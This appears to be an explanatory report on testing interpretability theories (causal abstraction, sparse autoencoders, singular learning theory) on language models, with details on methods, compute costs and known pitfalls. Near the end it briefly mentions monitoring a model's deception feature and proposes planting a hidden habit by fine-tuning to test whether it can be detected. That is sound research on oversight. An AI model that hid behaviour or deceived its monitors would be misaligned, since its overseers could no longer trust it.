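Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for directions in the activation instead of single neurons. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The method rotates this space so that the variable lines up with a few of the axes, swaps the values on those axes, and rotates back:

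h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

R is the rotation, h_base and h_source are the activations on the two prompts, ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m is a list with a 1 for each axis to swap and a 0 for the rest. Gradient descent adjusts only R, leaving the model's parameters fixed, to make the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The search therefore maximizes the model's agreement with the algorithm, and researchers then cite that agreement as evidence that the model implements the algorithm. They measure it on examples not used in the search, but both main objections to the method arise from using agreement as both the target and the evidence.

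### From a toy network to 405 billion parameters

In one of the first tasks for the alignment search, a network had to say whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the task with a network of fewer than a thousand parameters, in three layers of 16 neurons each. According to Wu and colleagues, until 2023 researchers had used causal abstraction only on small models fine-tuned for a single task.

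Their own study used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared four algorithms that all solve the price task perfectly, so answers alone were not enough to tell them apart. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The best IIA was 0.90 for an algorithm with the lower-bound check as its variable and 0.86 for one with both checks. An algorithm that computes the midpoint of the bounds reached 0.70, and one that stores the two bounds as a single unit reached 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two and 0.60 for the others, so the good hypotheses beat this baseline by a much wider margin than the bad ones.

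The alignment also held up on new prompts. A rotation trained with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 on prompts with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Putting an irrelevant sentence before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best score only to 0.83. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the bounds. But the task is very simple, and the team chose it partly because the models available in early 2023 failed at most tasks that needed an intermediate step.

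The largest published test appears to be on Llama 3.1 405B, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Northeastern University. The model reads a short story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and must say what one of them believes is in a container. Of the 15 models tested, only three got more than 80% right both with and without information about who could see whom: Llama 3.1 405B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B got only 31% right when the story included that information, so for abilities like this, a small model has no working mechanism to study.

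The researchers hypothesized that the model first represents the right drink's position in the story (first or second) and only later retrieves the drink itself. In one test, the answer to the base story was coffee, the second drink, and the answer to the source story was tea, the first. The researchers copied the final token's activation from the source story to the base story in the 70-billion-parameter model. Copying it at a middle layer produced "beer", the first drink in the base story, while copying it at a later layer produced "tea". "Beer" was not the answer to either story, so it is hard to explain unless the middle layers store the drink's position.

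Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in the 405-billion-parameter model, using 80 story pairs per experiment. They ran it remotely on the shared National Deep Inference Fabric. They swapped only whole activations in this model because they lacked the compute for a finer test, isolating the relevant directions, which they had run on the 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, so the largest test of causal abstraction is well short of today's frontier scale.

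### What the search costs

A single alignment on Alpaca took about an hour and a half on one A100. The whole study took roughly two weeks on 16 A100s, or about 5,400 A100-hours, because the team had to search many combinations of layer, token and algorithm, with three random starts for each. Based on the chips' advertised speeds, that is about 1,700 H100-hours, or some 40% of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter.

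Most of the compute goes to running the model forwards and backwards, and this grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A single alignment on a model with 70 billion parameters would therefore take about five H100-hours, which most groups could get. Repeating the whole Alpaca search at that size would take about 17,000 H100-hours, or six months on four H100s. At 405 billion parameters, the search would take close to 100,000. These are rough estimates, and they leave out the extra layers to be searched in a larger model. A group with a good guess about where to look can avoid nearly all of this computation.

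The rotation grows more slowly than the model. For one token, R is a square matrix with as many rows as the activation has numbers, so it has 16.8 million entries for Alpaca and 205 million for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues say this is feasible if the rotation has a GPU to itself. Aligning ten tokens together in Alpaca would take 1.6 billion entries, which was too many to train on an A100. Their method also learns how many axes a variable needs, whereas the original method required the researcher to guess the number and rerun the search for each guess.

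Prakash and colleagues used a method that needs less compute for the 70-billion-parameter model, and two A100s were enough to run it. They computed up to 500 candidate directions from saved activations, then trained only a mask that selects some of them, with 80 examples per experiment.

Checking an alignment on new prompts takes much less compute than finding it, because the rotation is already trained and the researcher only has to run the model. In that respect, causal abstraction is among the theories that need less compute to test. But it is hard to decide what a good score proves.

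### Illusory subspaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping part of an activation can change a model's answer as predicted even when the model doesn't store the tested variable there.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the amount is above the lower bound and −1 when it isn't, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could push the answer to "Yes", but it is 0 on every prompt. Swapping either number alone does nothing. Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Their components along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so replacing the base's component with the source's gives

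(−1, 0) + (2/√2)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it never takes on a real prompt, and the answer flips. The researcher would wrongly conclude that v holds the lower-bound check, when the swap has only activated a pathway that the network doesn't use on real prompts. A search that selects any direction with the right effect can easily find v.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a model that completes sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common inside a model's MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They think the risk is lower in the residual stream, the running total that carries information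 from layer to layer, and they found a direction there that held up in further experiments. This is somewhat reassuring about the Alpaca study, which worked on the residual stream.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and others argued in a 2024 reply that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a direction and depend on what counts as a cause. (By then, Geiger was also an author of the conference version of the paper the reply criticizes.) The point about causes is fair, since the direction does change the answer. But the model never uses this pathway on ordinary prompts, which matters to anyone who wants to know how it handles them.

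Solving this problem doesn't require more compute. In an MLP layer, a researcher can remove the part of the direction that the output step ignores and repeat the swap. In the example, that leaves only the second number, which is the same on both prompts, so the effect disappears. Swapping whole activations, as in the test on Llama 3.1 405B, also avoids this particular illusion, because the network itself produced the inserted activation. However, a whole activation may hold several variables at once.

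### Unrestricted mappings

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and networks may well store some information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues, at ETH Zürich and EPFL, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can still be reached from every layer, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers with a neuron to spare in each, and that the network solves the task. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable the algorithm needs and put it on its own axis. After the swap, the map can translate the result back into an activation that makes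 the network give the required answer, so the map is in effect running the algorithm itself.

This also happens in practice. The team used the task with Juana and Kristi and models from the Pythia suite with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a small neural network as the map, they got perfect IIA on untrained models with random parameters. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

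One reply is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout training. Wu and colleagues had run a similar control with rotations on a randomly initialized 7-billion-parameter model. The best alignment reached 69%, against 66% for always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% on all their checks with new prompts. Another reply is to require such checks for every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on names that were not in its training data, it failed too.

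Neither reply settles the matter. A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite a growing list of apparent examples. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the information is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled rule for doing that. The result of a test on new prompts depends on how much they differ from the original ones. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in a second set of stories, but the directions that carried the information were quite different. A rotation fitted to one set might therefore well fail on the other, even if the theory were right about both.

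The theory therefore needs a further assumption about how networks store information, and running the same search on a bigger model can't supply it. Wu and colleagues expected chance alignments to be more common in very large models. Repeating the search on a random model of the same size guards against these false matches and requires no language-model training, though it roughly doubles the compute needed.

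Compute could still help test the assumption itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because of how the linear map followed the 410-million-parameter model's learning, but they say they can't justify this formally. A university group could repeat the comparison on the checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, which is about thirty times larger. If the linear map stopped following the model's learning at that size, that would count against relying on rotations in larger models.

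## Sparse coding, from neuroscience: tests that need activations in bulk

A test of causal abstraction starts with a guess about which variables a model computes. Sparse coding looks for such variables without one. It describes each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, which it learns from the activations themselves. Prakash and colleagues needed only 80 pairs of stories per experiment to test their guess, but learning a list of features takes millions or billions of activations, so the researcher has to run the model over a large body of text.

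### From the visual cortex to language models

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why cells in the brain's first visual area respond to short edges at particular angles. They had an algorithm learn a set of patterns from small patches of natural photographs, so that adding up just a few of the patterns would reproduce any patch. The learned patterns looked much like the edges the cells respond to. This suggested that the brain uses a sparse code, in which only a few cells out of many are active for any one image.

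A related problem in studying language models is that a single neuron often activates for several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more at nearly right angles. The features interfere with each other a little, which does no harm as long as few are active at once.

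If this is right, every activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and recovering them is the problem Olshausen and Field worked on. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made that connection and adopted their method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Their tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The researcher trains it on activations from one place in a language model, whose own parameters stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths c, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

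c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The rows of the matrix M are the feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, which together form the dictionary. The encoder measures how well x matches each direction and adds an offset from the list b. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, which switches those features off. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results.

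Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the active features. Without this penalty, the network could use hundreds of features for every activation, and none of them would have to mean anything. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

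Suppose the activation is (1, 1). The features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1, rebuild it exactly, with a total strength of 2. A single feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it exactly, but with a strength of 1.41, so the loss is lower with the single feature. Every feature is fixed at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty on total strength by making its features longer and their strengths smaller.

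OpenAI researchers later removed the penalty on feature strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a TopK version, in which the encoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This version is easier to tune because the researcher chooses the number of active features directly, but it no longer discourages large feature strengths.

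### From 70 million parameters to GPT-4

The 2023 paper had five authors, none of whom listed a university. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs were with EleutherAI. Cunningham was also with MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Ewart was also with the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and Robert Huben gave no affiliation. The five worked mainly on the Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters, whose residual stream activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers.

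To judge thousands of features, the researchers had GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and describe what the passages had in common. A model then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. One feature, for the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as representing "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. On average, the features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but their lead shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

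Cunningham and colleagues also edited features on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They needed fewer edits to push its output towards a different name than when they edited principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

Companies scaled the method up within a year, and by 2024 they could train dictionaries on models near the frontier of the day. Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens, and found that results changed predictably with dictionary size and sparsity. Outsiders couldn't check the GPT-4 dictionary, because OpenAI keeps that model's activations secret and released dictionaries only for open models.

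Public work since then has concentrated on open-weight models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) covers all layers of the Gemma 2 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it the first large open collection. Llama Scope, also from 2024, covers Llama 3.1 8B. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 or 131,000 features, and reuses them to correct biases in reward models (models that score answers during training). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

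The newest collection, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), comes from the developers of the Qwen models and has dictionaries for every layer of seven models. The largest model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and the largest that uses all its parameters has 27 billion. The collection contains 544 dictionaries, counting each layer and setting separately. A university group can download one and start work the same day, but it can't reproduce one exactly because the Qwen team trained them on its in-house data.

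### What a dictionary costs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the clearest public compute figures. Chanin, a researcher at University College London, MATS and Decode Research, trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion parameters. On one H100, training took about 12 hours with 1.5 billion tokens and about 3 hours with 300 million.

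That is for one dictionary at one site. A layer has at least three sites of interest: the residual stream, the output of the attention block and the output of the MLP block. Anyone who wants to know whether the features are stable also has to repeat the training from several random starting points, or seeds. At 12 hours each, the total grows quickly:

| Dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B | Number | H100-hours |
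|---|---|---|
| One layer, one site | 1 | 12 |
| All 26 layers, one site | 26 | 312 |
| All 26 layers, three sites | 78 | 936 |
| The same with five seeds | 390 | 4,680 |

The figure in the last line is more than the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and it covers only one dictionary size. It is an upper estimate, because one pass of the language model over the text can supply activations for many dictionaries.

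Sharing a pass like that usually means storing the activations. At 16-bit precision, 1.5 billion activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B take up about 7 terabytes. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose activations each have 8,192 numbers, they take up 25 terabytes per layer, or about 2,000 terabytes for all 80 layers. Running the model again for each layer avoids the storage but uses more compute. Assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one forward pass of the 70B model over 1.5 billion tokens takes about 150 H100-hours. Eighty passes take about 12,000 H100-hours, or roughly half that if each pass stops at the layer being studied.

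In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found that most of this storage is unnecessary. They trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed amount of training and varied how many different activations they used, repeating the smaller sets more often. When they trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, using 40 million different activations worked nearly as well as using 1.28 billion different ones. That cuts the storage from about 10 terabytes to a third of a terabyte, which is very useful for a group with little disk space. Across their settings, the storage needed fell by a factor of 4 to 64, and the number of different activations needed roughly doubled with each doubling of the dictionary. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and one measure of quality, which tracks whether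 specific features take over parts of general ones, sometimes got worse with more varied data.

Evaluating a dictionary can take more compute than training it. Chanin spent about 84 H100-hours training 16 dictionaries and 500 to 650 evaluating snapshots of them. Including preliminary experiments, the project took roughly 1,400 to 2,600 H100-hours, or two to four weeks on four H100s, which is more compute than most academic groups can get.

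### Features against simple probes

Once dictionaries were public, groups could test them without training their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on models with 9 and 8 billion parameters, which fit on a single GPU. Three of the five authors were at MIT, and the other two listed no affiliation.

Their test used probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. If features match the concepts that a model uses, a probe built on a few features should learn faster and generalize better than one built on raw activations. The advantage should be greatest when training examples are few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or differ from the test examples.

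The researchers collected 113 classification tasks. For each task, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on 16 or 128 of them. They compared two toolkits, one with five ordinary methods on raw activations and one that also included the feature probes. They used validation data to choose which method from each toolkit to use on the test set. This was fair because choosing by test score would have favoured the toolkit with more methods.

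With plenty of data, feature probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly when they were available. With scarce or unbalanced data, they did not improve average performance. The researchers also compared a feature probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. The feature probe was no better with mislabelled data, and on eight tasks with altered test examples, it was often worse.

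Readable features did help explain some failures. The researchers trained one probe to detect the phrase "living room" and tested it on text in a different language. A language model had labelled one of the probe's eight features as objects and materials in scientific experiments. Dropping the irrelevant features, which left only the one for living rooms, improved the probe a little. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, but simple methods found similar problems.

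They write that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks", which is appropriately cautious. Still, 113 tasks is a lot, and Chanin cites two other unfavourable results from 2025. In the comparison *AxBench*, simple prompting changed a model's behaviour better than editing features did. A Google DeepMind report found dictionaries disappointing on a safety-related probing task, and according to its title, the team was giving dictionary research lower priority.

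### Whether the benchmarks can tell

Today's dictionaries may be poor, and better ones may do better. To make better ones, researchers have to be able to recognize them, but nobody knows the true features of a language model. Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores, most of them from a collection called SAEBench. Chanin examined six of its tests.

He ran each test several times on the same dictionary to see how much the score varied by chance. He also tracked the scores during training, when a good measure ought to rise. Finally, he used an artificial "model" whose activations are sums of 16,384 known features, so he could measure how many of them a dictionary had found.

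Two of the tests failed badly. One removes the features linked to a misleading attribute, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much this reduces the bias. The other checks whether removing the features for one profession leaves classifiers for other professions intact. At some common settings, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. On the artificial model, a perfect dictionary scored lower on the bias-removal test than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

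The most reliable test was an adapted version of the 113 probing tasks, but even that was weak at close comparisons. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven simply measured reconstruction. Most published improvements to sparse autoencoders are about this size, so some may well be noise.

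In another check, which bears on the claim that features are meaningful, he replaced a Gemma Scope dictionary with a random one that had the same number of active features. The random dictionary scored 0.69 on the test that uses written descriptions, compared with 0.79 for the real one, and its probes were 75% accurate, compared with 88%. The real dictionary is clearly better, but the random one gets most of the same score without learning any features, so a high score alone is weak evidence that features are meaningful. A 2026 paper by Korznikov and others goes further and reports that random baselines match trained dictionaries on several tests. Chanin's results don't support that for his own random baseline.

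### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), a University of Chicago study, covered ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, often at the first token of a text, which draw the model's attention mechanism to that token. In the middle layers of the ten models, these values caused 70 to 99.9% of the variance in activations to lie along a single direction.

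This distorts the usual measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained. Suppose the variance totals 1,000 units, and 999 of them lie along one direction. A dictionary that reproduces that direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance has an error of only a third of a unit, so it explains 99.97% of the variance. Delisle and Tan found nearly the same result in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

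It also distorts the ranking of features by importance, which researchers measure by removing a feature and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. In five of the ten models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In Llama 3.1 70B, 38% of the top 50 had a counterpart, also below the rate for the whole dictionary.

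The TopK rule is largely responsible. A dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with dozens that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK doesn't penalize strength, so both solutions are equally good, and each training run finds a different set of dozens. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important. The 2023 loss penalizes total strength, which favors fewer, better-aligned features, as in the example with (1, 1). With that loss, 95 to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models on which the researchers compared the two methods.

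Delisle and Tan fix this simply by subtracting the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking works about as well and needs no retraining. Reconstruction scores are more misleading for some public dictionaries than for others. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are hardly affected. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the reported error. In Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the reported error if the extreme activations are included, but nearly equal to the reported error once they are filtered out, as the Qwen team did in training.

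This test needed little compute for a university test on a 70-billion-parameter model. The dictionaries had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from 5 million tokens, which take about half an H100-hour to compute and 82 gigabytes to store. Two H200s, the H100's successor with more memory, were enough. However, Koriagin and colleagues found on an 8-billion-parameter model that a dictionary of that size needs at least 16 million different activations to get close to its best performance. Some of the instability may therefore come from too little data, but that can't explain all of it, because the same recipe gave stable top features on the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker.

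### Completeness, stability and usefulness

Researchers have found recognizable features in language models of every size they have tried, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* takes this as a sign of how language models in general organize information. The claims that go beyond this have weaker support.

No dictionary so far is complete. With 64 active features per token, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and their repair reduced this error by less than 5% in most models. More compute may not close the gap. Koriagin and colleagues extrapolated their results to an unlimited dictionary and unlimited data, and estimated that 32 active features per token would explain at most 76% of the variance. An ordinary dictionary reached the same level with about 100 active features per token,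 but an explanation with 100 parts is harder to read.

The stability problem is only partly solved, because even with the dominant direction removed, only 44 to 68% of all features recur from one seed to another. Defenders can point to a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, cited by Delisle and Tan, which found that individual features often fail to recur but the spaces they span together largely do. Different runs might then be dividing up the same information in different ways. That is less reassuring for someone who wants to monitor a particular feature, such as one for deception, and finds it missing from the next dictionary.

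University groups are well placed to study this, but mostly on small models. For *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, a Columbia University study, Li (2026) had to train new dictionaries on the 70-million-parameter Pythia because no public release offered a second seed. Li mainly studied how switching off a feature affects the next layer's features. On public dictionaries, the set of active features changed in 74 to 89% of cases. A corrected method predicted the new feature strengths with a median error of 0.12, compared with 0.74 for the standard method, but was worse at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

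The best evidence that features are useful comes from *Qwen-Scope*. When a Qwen model answered an English question partly in Chinese, its developers ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. They also used features during further training to make such switches rarer and to stop the model from repeating itself endlessly. Developers do face both problems. But the results are the company's own, and a direction for "Chinese" is among the easier ones to find without a dictionary, for example by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on Chinese text. In *AxBench*, this kind of subtraction steered models better than features did.

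A dictionary can turn up a concept that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do. The probing study couldn't measure this advantage because all 113 of its tasks came with labels. It matters if the worry is that a model has learned something its developers don't suspect. A university group could test for this advantage on an open-weight model by planting a hidden habit through fine-tuning and asking two teams to find it, one with a dictionary and one without. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the fine-tuning would fit on two H100s. The dictionaries already exist, but they were trained on the model before fine-tuning and might miss the feature behind the habit.

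## Singular learning theory, from algebraic geometry: tests that sample around a trained model

Singular learning theory is about a trained model's parameters and how many other settings of them would have worked equally well, whereas sparse coding describes what the model computes on a piece of text. To test the theory, researchers move a model's parameters slightly in many random ways and record how much the loss rises.

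Two models can have the same loss even though one memorized its training data and the other learned a general rule. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) suggest that a number that distinguishes such models would help predict how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) hope that measurements repeated throughout training could reveal when and where a new mechanism forms in a large model.

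### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. That works for "regular" models, in which each parameter setting gives different predictions and the loss rises in every direction from the best setting.

Neural networks are not regular. If someone halves the weights and offsets that feed a ReLU layer, such as a sparse autoencoder's encoder, and doubles the weights that lead out of it, the network still computes exactly the same function. Swapping two neurons along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces, which can cross each other or come to sharp points. Mathematicians call these crossings and points singularities, and algebraic geometry has tools for studying them. In a 2009 book, Sumio Watanabe set out a statistical theory that allows for singularities.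 He used a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka to build it.

### The volume law

Watanabe's theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of how many settings are almost as good as the best one. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number m matter much less, and if m is 1 the logarithm disappears. λ equals d/2 in a regular model and is smaller in a singular one because redundant parameters leave more room near the minimum.

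Suppose a model has two parallel connections with weights u and v, so its output is (u + v)x, and the right output is always 0. The loss is proportional to (u + v)², which is zero wherever v = −u. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the possible settings fill a square of area 4. The settings with a loss below ε form a diagonal strip in which u + v lies between −√ε and √ε, with area 4√ε − ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the area by a factor of about 10, so λ = 1/2. For the regular loss u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a circle of area πε, which shrinks by a factor of 100, so λ = 1.

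| Loss | λ | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.040 |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 2.1 | 0.76 |

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives the last loss as an example. All three models have two parameters, but the third has far more good settings than the others. λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a good setting when the allowed error is halved.

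Watanabe proved that for a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the expected excess error on new data is about λ/n, where the classical formula has d/2 in place of λ. But a Bayesian learner averages over all possible settings, weighted by how well they fit the data, whereas a language model is a single setting reached by gradient descent. Furman and Lau say it is unknown whether the link between λ and generalization holds outside the Bayesian case. The volume law doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

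### Estimating the coefficient

For a trained model, the relevant quantity is the local learning coefficient, which applies the volume law only to the neighbourhood of the trained parameters w*. Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. In 2023, Lau and others proposed an estimator that samples the neighbourhood instead:

1. Compute the loss at the trained parameters, L(w*).
2. Take a noisy gradient step from the current parameters w, changing them by −(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] plus random noise with variance η.
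3. Repeat this a hundred times or more, recording the loss at each step, and average the losses.
4. Subtract the starting loss and rescale: λ̂ = nβ × (average L(w) − L(w*)).

The noise pushes the parameters away from where they started. The gradient ∇L pulls them towards lower loss, with a strength set by nβ, and the term with γ pulls them back towards w*. The step size is η. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

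A single direction shows why the rescaling works. Suppose the loss rises as ½μs² in that direction, where s is the distance from w* and μ is the curvature. Without the pull towards w*, a long run of noisy steps raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average, whatever the curvature. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, so the d directions of a regular model add up to d/2, as they should. A direction in which the loss doesn't change contributes 0.

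The pull complicates this. With it, the direction contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. With those values, a direction with curvature 1,000 contributes 0.495 to the estimate, one with curvature 10 contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.005. The estimate therefore depends only partly on how many directions the data constrain, and also on the curvature of each direction and the researcher's settings.

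### What an estimate costs

A noisy gradient step takes about as much compute as a training step on the same amount of text. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps, each step on 32 passages of 2,048 tokens. One estimate took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, or half a minute per step. By the 6PD formula, this is 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 should finish that in 45 minutes at the speed assumed earlier, so the code could have been tuned to run faster.

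At the measured speed, estimating the coefficient at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take 540 GPU-hours, or less than six days on four H200s. A single estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 35 GPU-hours, but memory would be the bigger obstacle. The GPUs have to hold the current parameters, the gradients, a copy of w* and, in the variant Urdshals and colleagues used, a running record of gradient sizes used to adapt the steps. At 2 bytes per number, these take up 560 GB, which fills seven H100s even without activations.

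A researcher must also search for settings that work, which multiplies the compute needed. Urdshals and colleagues needed a step size of 10⁻³ for their smallest model and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their largest. Still, a well-equipped university group could run estimates on much larger models than anyone seems to have tried, so compute is probably not the main obstacle to testing this theory.

### Networks with a known answer

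The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply an input by one matrix after another with no ReLU or similar function in between. Such a network computes only what a single matrix could, but its parameters are highly redundant. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for its learning coefficient.

Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula, whether they started from a known best setting or from one found by ordinary training. The comparison is not quite exact, because the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best settings, while the estimator measures the one near a particular setting. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but couldn't be sure.

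They ran two further checks on small ReLU networks. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, the estimator agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the whole dataset at each step. They also rescaled neighbouring layers, as in the halving and doubling example, by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. Such rescaling doesn't change the true coefficient, and the estimate stayed constant as long as they adjusted the step sizes by hand to match.

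For larger networks with ReLU or similar functions, which include all language models, nobody knows the true value. Furman and Lau say that finding it will require substantial progress in mathematics. More compute wouldn't help researchers check the estimate, since they have no known value to compare it with. Furman was at Timaeus, a research organization that works on singular learning theory, and had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. Lau was at the University of Melbourne.

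### Language models

Work on language models began with small transformers. According to Ji and colleagues, changes in the coefficient during training mark stages of learning, and a version that varies only one component's parameters distinguishes the roles of different attention heads. Researchers then developed susceptibilities, which measure how a component's average loss over nearby parameter settings responds to a small change in the data, such as the addition of a little more computer code. Susceptibilities are calculated with the same sort of sampling, so any problem with the samples affects them too.

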